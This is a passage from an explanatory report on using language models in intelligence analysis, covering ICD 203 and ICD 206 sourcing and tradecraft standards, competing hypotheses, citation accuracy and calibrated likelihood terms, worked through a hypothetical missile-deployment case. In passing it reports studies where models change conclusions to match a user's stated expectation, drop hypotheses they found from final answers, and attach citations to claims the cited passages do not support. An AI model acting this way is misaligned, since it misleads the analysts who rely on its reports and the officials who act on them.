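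Finding more material does not guarantee a better forecast. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied financial analysts around the 2023 launch of an AI platform by FactSet, a financial data company. Adopters used 40 percent more distinct sources and covered 34 percent more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 percent. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining a wider mix of information, especially under a heavy workload. They did not assign analysts to the platform at random, and company forecasts differ from military ones. Still, an analyst with 400 reports and a day to write has the kind of workload that made the problem worse in their study. Even if a search recovers the eight depot reports, she has to decide how much weight to give them against the other 392.

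### Alternatives that share an assumption

Suppose the draft on State A includes three alternatives: State A might move the missiles after 60 days instead of 30, send them to another part of the border, or move only half of them. All three assume that the launchers work, so the depot reports count against each one. A reviewer could still easily mark standard 4 as met.

Colleagues in the same office can share a blind spot, but it is easier to miss when a model writes the alternatives. The model can produce five polished ones in seconds, all based on the same summary and all written after its main judgment. A second model will not help much unless it works from the original reports instead of the first model's summary.

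Under Standard 3, products should state the assumptions an argument depends on and explain what follows if they are wrong. To check the alternatives, the analyst can write down what has to be true for each one to happen. If the same assumption appears under all of them, she needs another hypothesis in which it is false. For State A, that might be "the army wants to deploy but cannot".

How the analyst words her request also affects the model's answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on artificial data with a planted correct conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed in one direction. If the analyst reveals that she expects a deployment, a very capable model may drop a sound alternative. An intelligence element that chooses its model on accuracy alone could end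 up with one that is easily swayed.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence services have long taught structured techniques to counter such habits. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out in eight steps in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. People tend to pick a favorite explanation and look for evidence that supports it, so Heuer's method has the analyst list all the reasonable explanations first, then the evidence, and then compare each piece of evidence with every explanation. She tries to disprove explanations and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. She then checks how far the result depends on a few key items, reports on the other explanations as well as the preferred one, and names future events that would change her mind.

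For State A, part of the comparison might look like this:

| Evidence | Deployment within 30 days | Exercise, with no deployment | Wants to deploy but cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| More troops near the border | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Crews building permanent missile shelters there | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Launchers returning to a depot for repairs | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

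The eight depot reports help her choose between explanations, but the troop movements that may fill 300 of the 400 reports do not, because they fit every explanation. A summary that gives most space to the most common subject would bury the evidence that matters most in this method.

The technique cannot support or reject an explanation that nobody listed. According to *Analytic Abduction* (2026), a proposal for a more formal method, the technique also leaves the analyst to judge unaided how different causes interact and how much evidence is enough to commit to one hypothesis.

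The older evidence on people using such techniques is mixed. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes two experiments. In 2000, Folker found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of two trials. In 2004, Cheikes and colleagues found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes), but only in people without a professional intelligence background.

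In an early test published by Lawfare, ChatGPT was given Heuer's eight steps and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war with Ukraine. The article described the output as superficial without careful prompting.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers built 988 cases from scientific papers, accident investigations, computer failures and company filings, and removed the conclusions. They asked 15 models to propose hypotheses, once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques, including Heuer's. Another model then compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings.

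The techniques' effect on the average rating ranged from a gain of 88 points for one model to a loss of nearly 60 for another, and the weaker models did not reliably gain more. The breakdown by field is more useful for intelligence work. In the three scientific fields, where the researchers wanted a single hypothesis, the techniques lowered the average rating of 12 of the 15 models. In the finance, computing and accident cases, which called for several hypotheses, as Standard 4 does, they raised it for 11 of the 15.

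Zhong and colleagues also noticed a fault that matters for standard 4. In several of the records they inspected, a model had found plausible explanations while working through the techniques, then left some of them out of its final answer. An analyst who sees only the final draft would not know about them, so she should ask for the full list or the whole table of evidence.

Hypotheses from three of the 15 models, working without the techniques, also ranked above those that Zhong and colleagues had drawn from the experts' own documents. This suggests that a strong model can propose explanations that a specialist did not write down. The judging model rated hypotheses on grounding, insight and breadth, not on whether they later proved correct, so the result does not show that the explanations were true. The judging model's overall ranking closely matched that of human experts on 1,500 comparisons.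 But none of the cases came from intelligence work, where an adversary may plant evidence, and newer models have replaced the strongest ones in the test.

### Which order of work to choose

Ellis expects AI coworkers at the CIA to test analysts' conclusions as well as help with drafts, according to The Cipher Brief. Both are useful, but an analyst has to form her own position before a model can test it, while a model's draft gives her one to react to.

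Letting the model draft first saves the analyst the most time, but it exposes her to all the problems described above. She may also lose the skill she needs to notice them. The RAND report *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) advises the Department of the Air Force to plan against the loss of analytic skills as it adopts AI, for instance by developing datasets for training analysts.

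An analyst who makes her own judgment before consulting the model at least has something to compare the draft with. Participants in the West Point experiment worked in this order, and few of them changed their judgments after receiving wrong advice. But Kahn and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show that the order protected anyone.

A serious objection to judging before reading the model's draft is that the analyst may become attached to her own answer. ICD 203 warns about previous judgments as well as other people's. The analyst can reduce the risk by writing down more than one possible answer. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool with which an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments and then tests both against a set of documents. The paper offers worked scenarios and expert feedback but no controlled trial.

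The model can also act as a critic of the analyst's draft. IARPA began its REASON program in 2023 to build tools that would suggest evidence the analyst had not considered and help her see which explanation has the most support, but would not write the report. IARPA (2022) compared the tools to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. It has said they will be independently tested, but its public descriptions give no results. *Intelligence Without Integrity* also gives reason for caution, since a model told to attack a judgment may find fault because it was asked to. The analyst should treat its criticisms as leads to follow up in the source reports.

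None of these studies compared the three orders directly, and none tested working US intelligence analysts. For judgments that matter, the evidence on balance supports judging first and then using the model as a critic. The case for this order rests partly on indirect evidence and partly on the fact that analysts can't compare a draft with a view they never formed. For finding facts, the Munich experiment supports using a model from the start.

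She can judge first without reading all 400 reports. She could read 40 chosen at random, which takes two hours at three minutes each and gives her about a 57 percent chance of seeing at least one of the eight depot reports. Reading 80 takes four hours and raises the chance to about 84 percent. The sample has to be random because one picked by the model would repeat its omissions.

She would then write down two or three explanations and the assumption each depends on before opening the model's draft. After opening it, she would ask the model neutral questions about the launchers and have it look for reports that count against each explanation, including her favorite. If she changes her mind, she should be able to point to the report that changed it.

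This takes a good part of an analyst's day, and someone writing a two-line warning cannot do it. ICD 203 leaves room for that and lets elements write supplemental standards for their own missions. An element could require a written first judgment for major forecasts and set its drafting tool to withhold the draft until the analyst has entered that judgment.

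## How to source analysis that passed through a model

An analyst has to show the customer what her judgment is based on. Two of the tradecraft standards in ICD 203 govern this, and both are harder to meet when a model wrote the draft.

Under standard 1, a product should identify the sources and methodologies behind its judgments and describe what affects their quality and credibility. ODNI lists factors to consider, including accuracy, completeness, age, possible deception by an adversary, and the source's access, motivation, expertise and bias. Most of these suit a human informant or a sensor. The standard also covers methodologies, but ODNI gives no similar list for them.

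Under standard 3, a reader should be able to tell underlying intelligence information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. The distinction is easy to lose in a model's draft, which can present a fact from a report, a guess and a claim from the model's training data as plain statements in the same tone.

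### Citations, descriptors and summary statements

The detailed rules are in ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. They apply to "covered" products, the types that each element puts forward for a central list. An analyst who writes one has three main devices:

- A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. The analyst adds one whenever the text cites a source directly, or whenever a judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on a source. The endnote gives the originator, the title, the date, the classification and an identifier precise enough for a reader to find the document.
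- A source descriptor is a short account of what makes one source strong or weak.
- A source summary statement assesses the sources together: their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the key judgments, and where they corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them.

There is also an optional endnote, the appended reference citation, for background material that does not support any particular judgment.

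Several smaller rules in the directive become important when a model is involved. A citation should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so an analyst who has read a newspaper's account of a speech should cite the speech if she can get it. Descriptors of intelligence reports must come from the reports themselves, and an analyst who substantially changes one must note and explain the change. If a report describes its informant as having indirect access and a record of exaggeration, and a model shortens this to "a source", the descriptor has changed substantially without explanation.

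Elements must also keep a record, for at least a year, of any source that changes, disappears or has no place in their normal storage. One of ODNI's examples is the transcript of a chat session. In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but the wording fits a session with a model equally well. The reason for the rule applies even more strongly to models, because the same request can produce a different answer the next day, and a reader who wants to see what the analyst saw will need the stored version.

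For products with a stated time horizon, elements keep the record for the length of the horizon or for five years, whichever is shorter. Under a literal reading, they would need to keep the record of a 30-day forecast about State A for only 30 days. ODNI's example is a National Intelligence Estimate, which looks years ahead, so ODNI probably meant the rule to lengthen the retention period. Keeping the record of a short-term forecast for a year is safer.

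### Public and commercial information

ICD 206 allows ODNI to issue extra guidance when a new kind of source does not fit the standard endnote. Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024, does this for material from outside the classified system. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. It defines three categories, which Pangea Research quotes in a detailed account of the document:

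- Publicly available information is anything that someone has published or broadcast for the public, or that a member of the public could obtain, see or hear. A subscription newspaper counts.
- Commercially available information is data of a type that companies customarily sell or license to the public or to non-governmental buyers, together with data that companies supply only to governments.
- Open-source intelligence is intelligence derived exclusively from the other two that addresses a specific intelligence need.

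A news article about State A's army falls into the first category, and a purchased satellite image usually falls into the second. An assessment that combines them to answer a customer's question is open-source intelligence.

Pangea Research explains that finished assessments need full citations with descriptors, while a daily media summary mainly has to identify where each item came from. When a data provider did not create the data it supplies, the citation should give the original owner, the data's location and any changes the provider made. Analysts should cite the most stable location they can find, and they must preserve a rapidly changing source for at least a year if it helped shape the conclusions.

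Federal News Network reports that the 2024 version covers AI-generated reporting, as well as services such as classification models and generative systems. Ervin Zubic's practitioner summary, *ICS 206–01*, lists what an analyst should document: the tool, the model version and its settings, the origin of the training data, and performance measures such as precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the model flags).

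*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's post on the blog of the software vendor Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for a generative source. The descriptor names the platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A descriptor is meant to help readers judge whether to believe a source, but this one tells them little beyond how the text was produced. Under ICD 206, the analyst would also go to National Geographic itself, because it is the more original source. An analyst who copies the sample should add what she checked.

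The larger limit is that ICS 206-01 regulates only the citing of public, commercial and open-source material, though it applies across the IC, including to products that mix open and classified sources. The State A analyst has 400 intelligence reports on a classified network. If her product also cites a commercial image, the standard governs that citation, but it does not clearly cover the use of a model to summarize the classified reports. She could follow it by analogy. ODNI could also extend it, since ICD 206 directs the heads of elements to identify new types of sources that the existing endnote does not fit. Jason Barrett, the IC's open-source executive, called the standard "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

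### Source, methodology or writing tool

Neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 assigns language models to a category. A model could count as any of three things, each requiring different content in the product.

| If the model counts as | The product needs |
|---|---|
| A source | An endnote naming the model, its version and the date; a descriptor of its reliability; a stored record of the prompt and the answer |
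| A methodology | An explanation of what the model did, to which material, and how well it does that kind of work |
| A writing tool | Citations to the underlying reports, and nothing about the model |

ICD 505's duty to tell recipients about AI is separate from all this, and it applies whichever answer is right.

The wording of ICD 206 favors treating the model as a source. Its glossary defines a source as an originator or a parcel of information that provides material which "comprises, contributes to, affects, or is used to evaluate" the basis for analysis. A model's summary surely affects the basis for the missile judgment. Pangea Research reads ICS 206-01 the same way and compares a model to a human informant, with its training data as its access, its accuracy rate as its reliability, and its known failures as its limitations.

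Comparing a model to a human informant works well for a classifier that finds launchers in satellite images, because someone can measure its accuracy on images where the answer is known. It works less well for a summary, because the model's training data are little help in judging whether it represented the 400 reports correctly. Unlike a human informant, who has seen or heard something the analyst has not, a model that summarizes her own reports adds no new observation.

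Counting the model as a source can also mislead the customer. If an endnote lists three reports and a model's summary of them, the judgment appears to have four supporting sources when it has three. Analysts can avoid this by following the rule to cite the most original source, in this case the reports.

Treating the model as a writing tool, like spelling software, makes sense when it shortens a paragraph the analyst wrote from reports she had read, but not when it chose which reports to mention. In the first case the model affects only the paragraph's style, while in the second it affects what evidence the customer hears about.

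Most analytic uses of a model are best described as methodology, but the rules cover methodology least. Standard 1 calls for a description of methodologies, yet ICD 206 does not require an endnote for them. An appended reference citation may note the use of an analytic technique, but the note is optional and appears at the back of the product. The source summary statement is a better place to describe the methodology, because it explains how far the reader can trust the evidence as a whole.

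How to source a sentence depends on how the analyst used the model. She can classify the sentence by asking what would still support it without the model's output. If reports she has read support it on their own, the model was a writing tool. If that support depends on the model having translated, counted or selected the reports correctly, the model was a methodology. If nothing else supports the sentence, the model was the source.

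On this test, the same paragraph can count as a tool's work in one product and a methodology's in another, depending on how much the analyst checked. The treatment differs because the customer's exposure to the model's mistakes differs between the two products. Chris Rasmussen, ODNI's senior open-source adviser, took a compatible position when he told GovCIO Media & Research that analysts who use a machine's inferences or scores should be able to cite them, and then cite how they "were determined with the right specs underneath them".

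### Four cases

A model might translate one line of a speech by State A's defense minister as a promise that missiles "will soon be in place". The speech is the most original source, so the analyst cites the recording or transcript. The English wording depends on the model, which makes the model a methodology, and the descriptor should note that a machine translated the speech and whether a linguist has checked the translation. If the verb could also mean "may soon be in place", the difference matters a great deal to a forecast. The analyst can leave an unimportant line unchecked if she notes that, but she should ask a linguist about a line her judgment depends on.

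The descriptor for an intercepted message in the same language has to come from the original report. If the note about translation substantially changes the descriptor, the analyst must say so and explain why.

A model's summary of 400 reports contains two kinds of sentences. Some describe an event, such as "Two battalions arrived on Tuesday," and the analyst can check them against the original report and cite it. Others describe the whole collection, such as "Most reporting describes troop movements" or "No reporting suggests that the deployment is off." No single report can support these, and the last would be false if eight reports placed the launchers in a repair depot. For sentences about the collection, the model is a methodology, and the source summary statement should describe how it was used, for example that a model summarized 400 reports and the analyst read 80 of them, chosen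 at random.

She should not solve the problem by listing all 400 reports at the back. ODNI wants sourcing without "exhaustive source listings", and it forbids appending citations only to show how much research someone did. She also should not have the model write the source summary statement on its own. Any reports it left out of the summary would probably also be missing from the account of conflicting evidence.

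Citing the summary in place of the reports would also cause problems outside the product. ODNI has a technical specification for capturing source citations, partly so that collectors can analyze how often analysts use what they gather. If products cite a model's summary, the reports behind it will look unused, and their collectors may lose support for valuable work.

The hardest case is a claim that comes from the model's training data and appears in none of the reports. Suppose the draft contains the sentence "State A usually deploys its launchers within ten days of finishing their shelters", and none of the 400 reports mentions ten days. Only the model supports the sentence, so the model is the source, and a very poor one. The analyst can give its name and version, but she cannot describe the access behind the claim, because she doesn't know whether it came from a military journal, an anonymous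 forum or no source at all.

Human analysts also rely on knowledge they cannot footnote. ICD 203 allows an analyst's confidence to rest partly on her understanding of the topic, and ICD 206 encourages source summary statements to highlight subject matter expertise. This allowance should not extend to a model's unsourced claims. A reviewer can ask an analyst where she learned something, and she can remember, look it up or admit that she is unsure. A model's answer to the same question is more generated text, which needs checking as much as the original claim did. The analyst should therefore treat the ten-day figure as a lead. If she finds a report that supports it, she cites the report. If she has her own grounds for believing it, she can state it as her assumption and explain those grounds. Otherwise she deletes it.

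In the last case, a model wrote one of her sources, an article on a regional news site. The site is still the originator, and she cites the article as she would any other, but the descriptor changes. The model had no access to the events, so the article is only as good as the material fed into it, and she should look for that material. If ten such sites carry similar articles, they may all derive from one post, so she should not count them as corroborating each other in the source summary statement. An adversary could arrange this, which is why possible deception is on ODNI's list of factors.

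An analyst may be unable to tell that a machine wrote an article. The NSA's *Strategic Partnerships and AI-Based Technologies to Improve Trust in Multimedia* (2025) describes a course, offered for the 13th time in 2024, that teaches intelligence community staff to identify manipulated images, video and audio. The NSA article also covers SemaFor, a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. SemaFor produced almost 200 analytic techniques to detect such material, trace where it came from or explain why someone made it. Some of the techniques handle text, but most of the examples involve faces, lighting and sound. For a short written article, an honest source descriptor will often list the author as unknown.

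### How often citations fail to support the sentence

Many analytic tools use retrieval, in which the system searches a set of documents and gives the passages it finds to a model that writes an answer with citations. The citations make checking much faster, because an analyst can go straight to the cited report, but they also make it tempting not to check at all.

Almost all of a retrieval system's citations may lead to real documents and still fail as evidence. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical research questions and examined 4,649 of their citations to real papers and trials. Only 37.4 percent supported the claim they accompanied, 46.7 percent supported it partly, and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. A second rating, by a different model, put the wrong-paper share at 10.6 percent. Among the tested models, the wrong-paper rate was 13.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4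 and 20.2 percent for Qwen3.6. It was much higher for GLM-5.1, but that rate is based on only 97 citations.

If a draft on State A had 20 citations and the same overall rates applied, seven or eight would fully support their sentences, about nine would partly support them, and three would lead to the wrong report. The partly supporting citations are probably the most dangerous, because an analyst in a hurry could easily accept them. For example, a report of launchers on a road partly supports a sentence about launchers heading for the border.

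In an earlier test with similar results, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used web search, about 30 percent of its individual statements lacked support. The rate for whole responses is much higher because a single unsupported statement makes a response fail.

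These numbers come from the open web and the scientific literature, where a model can choose among millions of documents. The State A analyst's tool has an easier task, because it searches 400 reports already collected. *Cited but Unused* (2026) is closer to her situation, because the models were given passages to answer from. In four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, when an answer came from the passages, the citation led to a passage containing the relevant value 85.7 to 99.5 percent of the time.

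A more worrying result from the same study is that when those models answered from their training data instead, they still attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of the claims. Those citations could not have supported the claims, which had not come from the passages, but they would look the same to a reader as citations that did. The samples were small, with 35 to 70 such claims per model, and the models were much weaker than today's best, so the rates may not carry over. Still, the ten-day claim about State A's launchers could well arrive with a citation to a genuine report that contains nothing about ten days.

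*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, to see when the model would cite. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarizes the finding that whether a model adds a citation is separate from whether the cited passage supplied the claim. An analyst therefore cannot take a well-formed citation as a sign that the model used the cited report.

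Models do better on narrow questions about documents the analyst already has. The same literature review describes a 2026 study in which GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model, answered eight questions about journal articles with 86 to 98 percent accuracy, measured against answers that people had checked. An analyst could use a model this way to pull dates and places from each report, then verify those that her judgment depends on. Opening 20 cited reports at three minutes each takes an hour, which is reasonable for a paragraph that the customer will act on.

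### What ICD 505 requires of the tool

So far the burden has fallen on the analyst, but two clauses of ICD 505, ODNI's directive on AI, put part of it on the tool and its designers.

Section D.7.b requires AI to carry forward, "as appropriate and feasible", the handling requirements of the data it analyzes, such as limits on who may see that data. It also requires traceability of data between a model's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", but does not set a level of detail. A log showing that 400 reports went in and one paragraph came out would provide some traceability and might be enough to work out the paragraph's classification, but an analyst could not use it to find which report supports the second sentence.

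Section D.7.c comes closer to what analysts need. It directs elements to design their AI so that analysts can meet ICD 203 and ICD 206 "when relevant". ICD 206 requires a citation wherever a specific aspect of the analysis depends on a source, so compliance is impractical with a drafting tool that doesn't let analysts match sentences to reports. Together, the two clauses are a good argument that such a tool should link each factual sentence to the passage it came from.

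The qualifiers weaken that argument by different amounts. "When relevant" could exclude a scheduling assistant, but hardly software that drafts assessments. How much "to the maximum extent practicable" excuses depends on the case. A retrieval system can record which passages it gave the model, so an element would struggle to call that impracticable. Nobody can reliably trace a sentence to particular training data, so for sentences that draw on it, the clause probably requires only a warning that no passage supports them. ODNI does not name the official who decides what is practicable, but in practice it will be whoever approves the tool for the element.

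Both clauses make sourcing possible, but the analyst still has to do it. She can use a link from the tool to find a source, but she is responsible for the citation in the product. Neither clause covers free public chatbots, which are outside most of ICD 505, so an analyst who uses one on newspaper articles has to record the prompt, the answer and the date herself.

The registry of IC models that section D.4.d requires could help analysts write endnotes, because an entry would give them a stable identifier for the model and version they used, much as a serial number identifies a report.

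### Marking the State A draft sentence by sentence

SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that a machine-generated assessment should attach sources to each claim instead of ending with a bibliography, and should mark which content the system retrieved and which it inferred. ICD 206 already rules out a bare bibliography in covered products by requiring endnotes that correspond to numbers in the text. Marking inferences adds to that requirement because a model's inference is not information from a report, and it is not the analyst's judgment until she has considered and adopted it.

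Suppose the analyst's random sample turned up one report of launchers at a repair depot, and a search for the depot's name found the other seven. She now goes through the model's draft one sentence at a time.

| Sentence in the draft | Marking | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| State A has moved troops toward the border since last month. | Reported | Opens the cited reports and keeps the citations that hold up |
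| Crews there are building permanent missile shelters. | Reported, with another analyst's judgment inside it | Attributes the word "missile" to the imagery analysts who identified the shelters |
| The defense minister has promised that missiles will soon be in place. | Reported, through a machine translation | Cites the speech and has a linguist check the line |
| State A's launchers are ready to move. | Assumed | Rewrites it as an assumption and cites the eight reports against it |
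| State A usually deploys launchers within ten days of finishing their shelters. | None: no report supports it | Looks for a report, finds none and deletes it |
| State A will therefore move missiles to the border within 30 days. | Judged | Decides whether she believes it, and words it as a judgment |

The fourth sentence does the most damage, since the whole argument depends on it and the draft presents it as a fact. With that assumption stated openly, as standard 3 asks, the corrected passage might read:

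> State A has moved troops toward the border since last month. Imagery analysts identify new construction there as permanent missile shelters. The defense minister said in a speech on Monday that missiles would soon be in place. However, eight reports describe launchers returning to a depot for repairs. We assume State A can finish these repairs within two weeks, so we judge that it will move missiles to the border within 30 days. If the repairs take longer, the army will be unable to move the missiles in that time, whatever its leaders intend. Launchers leaving the depot would strengthen this judgment.

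Each of the first four sentences would have endnotes citing reports the analyst has opened. Together with the endnotes, the verbs distinguish the information from the analyst's own reasoning, so the customer doesn't need colored text or labels. She can keep the table in her working files for the reviewer.

She still hasn't given any grounds for the two-week figure. If she has none, she should tell the customer that she does not know how long the repairs will take. The judgment also lacks a term for how likely the move is, which standard 2 requires.

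## Stating likelihood and confidence in machine-assisted analysis

The corrected passage on State A states that the army "will" move its missiles if the repairs go as assumed. Under tradecraft standard 2 of ICD 203, the passage should also give a likelihood, the analyst's confidence and the causes of the uncertainty.

For likelihood, ODNI fixes the vocabulary. Analysts must use one of two sets of terms, which share the same percentages:

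| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of probability terms. A product that mixes sets must include a disclaimer that the terms express the same assessment of probability. A model's draft is worth checking for mixed terms because it may alternate "likely" and "probable" to avoid repeating a word.

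On the probability scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" spans 25 percentage points and "roughly even chance" only 10. Neighboring bands share an endpoint, so an analyst who puts an event at exactly 80 percent can choose either "likely" or "very likely". The scale does not include "possible", "may" or "could".

### How readers understand the terms

Sherman Kent, an early leader of CIA analysis, tried to attach numbers to words for likelihood in a 1964 article, because colleagues who agreed on a phrase could disagree about the odds behind it. Readers still differ, but *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) describes a survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider of 123 people, recruited through social media, whose answers were mostly close to Kent's.

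*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reports the medians from that survey. Readers put both "likely" and "probable" at 70 percent, well inside ICD 203's band. They put "unlikely" at 20 percent, the bottom of its band, and "improbable" at 10 percent, below the band, although ICD 203 treats the two words as equivalent. An analyst who writes "improbable" to mean 40 percent is following the directive, but a typical reader will take it to mean 10 percent.

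The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. The spread was 17.5 points for "improbable", 11.3 for "likely" and 4.9 for "about even". Negative wording generally seems harder to interpret. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites two studies, one by Smithson and colleagues and one by Wintle and colleagues, in which people translated negative terms into numbers less precisely or less consistently with official guidelines. It also cites Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 older studies, in which "possible" split readers into one group near zero and another near 50 percent.

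Printing the percentage band next to the term should help, and nothing in ICD 203 forbids it.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance of an event, such as missiles arriving at the border. Confidence describes the support for an analyst's judgment about that event, including her logic, the quantity and quality of her sources, and her understanding of the topic. She might give a roughly even chance that State A will hold an exercise because it has done so in about half of the past 20 years, or because she has no information either way. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but her confidence should be high in the first and low in the second.

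Agencies usually express confidence as high, moderate or low. A product that uses these levels must not put one in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have high confidence that State A will likely move its missiles" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader could take "high" to describe the chance of a move. An analyst can avoid this by writing two sentences: "State A is likely to move its missiles. We have high confidence in this judgment because..."

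After senior readers complained that confidence statements confused them, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in 2013 that separated confidence from likelihood. ODNI added the separation to ICD 203 in 2015.

A research paper from the National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), calls for serious thought about refining or replacing confidence levels. It also leaves open the options of keeping them with better guidance or doing nothing, and asks readers for their views. The 2007 version of ICD 203 did not define the levels, and agencies interpreted them differently. All gave most weight to the quality of sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Most products appeared to default to "moderate". The 2015 version improved on this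 by listing what confidence may be based on, but it still does not define high, moderate and low.

The paper's deeper criticism is that the same factors determine both likelihood and confidence. Good sources raise an analyst's confidence, and they also let her move her estimate toward 5 or 95 percent. The paper calls it nonsensical to judge with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. That seems right, because nobody can be almost certain on weak evidence. But the example shows only that the two measures are linked at the extremes, not that they are the same. In the middle of the scale, as with the exercise, confidence gives the customer information that the likelihood term cannot.

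Analysts can distinguish likelihood from confidence by asking how far one good new report would move the estimate. If it would barely move, confidence is high. This test fits ICD 203's advice to name indicators that would change the level of uncertainty, although ICD 203 does not define confidence this way.

### Three numbers that are not the analyst's confidence

The 2019 paper mentions AI as a possible way to calculate and convey uncertainty. A model can supply numbers, but figures about the same forecast can measure different things. Suppose the State A analyst's tool gives a 90 percent probability that the missiles will move. She runs the same request 20 times, and 18 of the drafts predict a move, which measures how consistent the tool's output is. Her element's records show that 72 of the 100 past statements to which the tool gave 90 percent proved true, which measures how accurate it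 has been at that stated probability.

**The probability the model writes out** is, at best, an estimate of likelihood. The model generates it like any other text, and it may have little connection with how reliable the answer is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of several models and found one pattern that tracked whether an answer was accurate and another that tracked the confidence the model wrote out. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means no relation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time whether or not they were right. Much larger models do better, as the test results below show.

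The share of runs that agree measures how stable the output is when the request stays the same, not how probable the event is. If a model consistently put the chance that the missiles will move at 60 percent, it would answer "yes" all 20 times an analyst asked whether they will move. The analyst might read that agreement as certainty.

The tool's record on past questions is the most useful of these numbers because it comes from comparing outputs with events. But it covers a whole class of statements, most of them about other subjects. An analyst can use it to interpret "90 percent" from this tool, but not to judge the quality of the reports on State A.

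None of them is the analyst's confidence, which depends on the reports, the reasoning and what she knows about State A's army. The method's record can inform her confidence, since she can reasonably trust a method more if it has worked before, but it can't replace her own assessment of the evidence. She should make that assessment before she sees the tool's number, which could otherwise anchor her judgment.

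The 18 matching drafts count as one piece of support. Reports from 20 informants can corroborate each other because the informants saw different things, but 20 runs of a model use the same 400 reports and have the same training. If the model tends to leave out the eight depot reports, it will probably do so in most of the runs.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) compared six models on thousands of questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.62, so they tended to do badly on the same questions.

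Averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, then by the standard formula, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts would. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.6, that is 20 / 12.4, or about 1.6 independent forecasts. This is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues measured the correlation between squared errors, while the formula uses the correlation between the errors themselves. Still, repeated runs of one model probably have more in common than runs of six different models, so 20 runs of one model may be worth little more than one.

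### From a model's 90 percent to an ICD 203 term

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The State A tool is not well calibrated, since only 72 of the 100 statements it rated 90 percent likely proved true.

With only 100 cases, the true rate could differ from 72 percent by chance. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the range for a proportion, gives a 95 percent interval of about 63 to 80 percent. Chance is a very poor explanation for the shortfall from 90 percent, because a tool that was right 90 percent of the time would get 72 or fewer out of 100 cases right less than once in a million tries.

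If the analyst used the tool's number directly, she would write "very likely", which covers 80 to 95 percent. But the record supports 72 percent, and the whole interval lies within the band for "likely". If the tool's statement is her only evidence, "likely" is the accurate term.

If the element had checked only 20 statements and 14 had proved true, the rate would be 70 percent, but the interval would run from about 48 to 86 percent. That range overlaps "roughly even chance", "likely" and "very likely". Even large tests often have samples this small at the top of the scale. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports a 300-question test in which Claude Opus 4.5 put the chance of an event at 90 percent or more only 20 times. An element with so little data should tell analysts that it cannot yet say which term the tool's number supports.

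A set of statements can also be large enough but cover the wrong questions. Suppose 60 of the 100 statements concerned whether State A and its neighbors would hold exercises they had already announced, and 57 were right. The other 40 concerned unannounced deployments, and only 15 were right. The total is still 72, but for the kind of statement the analyst is assessing, the record is 15 out of 40, or 38 percent, with an interval of about 24 to 53 percent. The best single term for that is "unlikely". She needs the record broken down by type of question and needs to know which version of the model produced it, since an updated model starts without a record.

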